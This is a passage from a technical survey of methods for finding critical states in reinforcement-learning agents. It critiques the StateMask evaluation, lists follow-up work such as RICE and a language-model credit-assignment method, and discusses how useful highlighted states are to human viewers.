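Disrupting the agent's actions at the steps StateMask chose hurt performance the most in every game. In Pong, disrupting the steps chosen by state value had almost no effect, which suggests that a high value is not a reliable sign that the agent's next action matters. The comparison has no baseline of randomly chosen steps, though, and all four methods had similar effects in StarCraft II, so disrupting any 10% of the agent's actions there might be enough to make it lose.

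The table also doesn't test HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues attribute the state-value method to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both groups used differences between action values. Some of the agents, including the one for Pong, didn't supply action values, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them for the best-minus-average score. Poor approximations may explain part of that score's disadvantage.

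The mask can miss important steps whose effects cancel out. If a random action at one step raises the total reward by as much as a random action at another step lowers it, the mask can randomise both without changing the total. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Later work has extended these methods in several directions:

- *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts the total reward from video and hides parts of the video to find the critical states.
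- *RICE* (2024) improves on StateMask and starts some training runs from the critical states it finds, so that an agent that has stopped improving can explore from there.
- *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) measures how much an action affects any event that the user specifies, not only the final reward, but it needs to know how the environment responds to each action.
- *MAGIC-MASK* adapts masking to groups of agents, which share information about the states they have masked.
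- *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model's hindsight. The model reads how a run continued and gives the agent feedback on each step. If the feedback greatly changes the agent's action probabilities in a state, the choice there probably matters.

The language-model method needed about 100 times fewer samples than averaging over simulated runs. The test used a tiny world where the agent fetches a key from one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. The researchers could calculate the correct answer there, which would be much harder in a realistic task.

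Much of this work uses important states to train agents rather than to explain them. For training, it doesn't matter whether a person would find a state interesting.

### Affecting the result and informing a viewer

In Pong, StateMask rates moments when the ball approaches the agent's paddle as most important and moments when it flies towards the opponent as least important. The agent's choice matters as the ball arrives, but as with Pacman and the nearby food, a viewer who knows the rules may learn nothing from a clip of that moment.

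Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which explanation best matched their intuition about a game in which one robot takes a penalty kick and another defends the goal. When the agent was nearly optimal, 71% chose StateMask's explanation over those of the other three methods, and 59% did so when the agent was weaker. However, a method that highlights what people already expect would do well on this question without teaching them anything. Cheng and colleagues say that showing important states to people "may not be ideal", and they hope to turn the states into descriptions of strategies. Grushin and colleagues likewise leave a study of safety margins with human supervisors to future work.

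States that hardly affect the outcome can also be informative. Suppose the courier always goes left at the Fork. Its reward would be the same if it went right, but someone who wants to meet it on the way needs to know which path it takes.

All these tests also depend on what the reward includes. If the left path crosses a flower bed and the designer forgot to penalise trampling it, the simulated loss from going left is zero. A researcher could count trampled flowers as a separate outcome and rerun the simulations, but only after someone notices the problem, perhaps in a clip of an ordinary trip.
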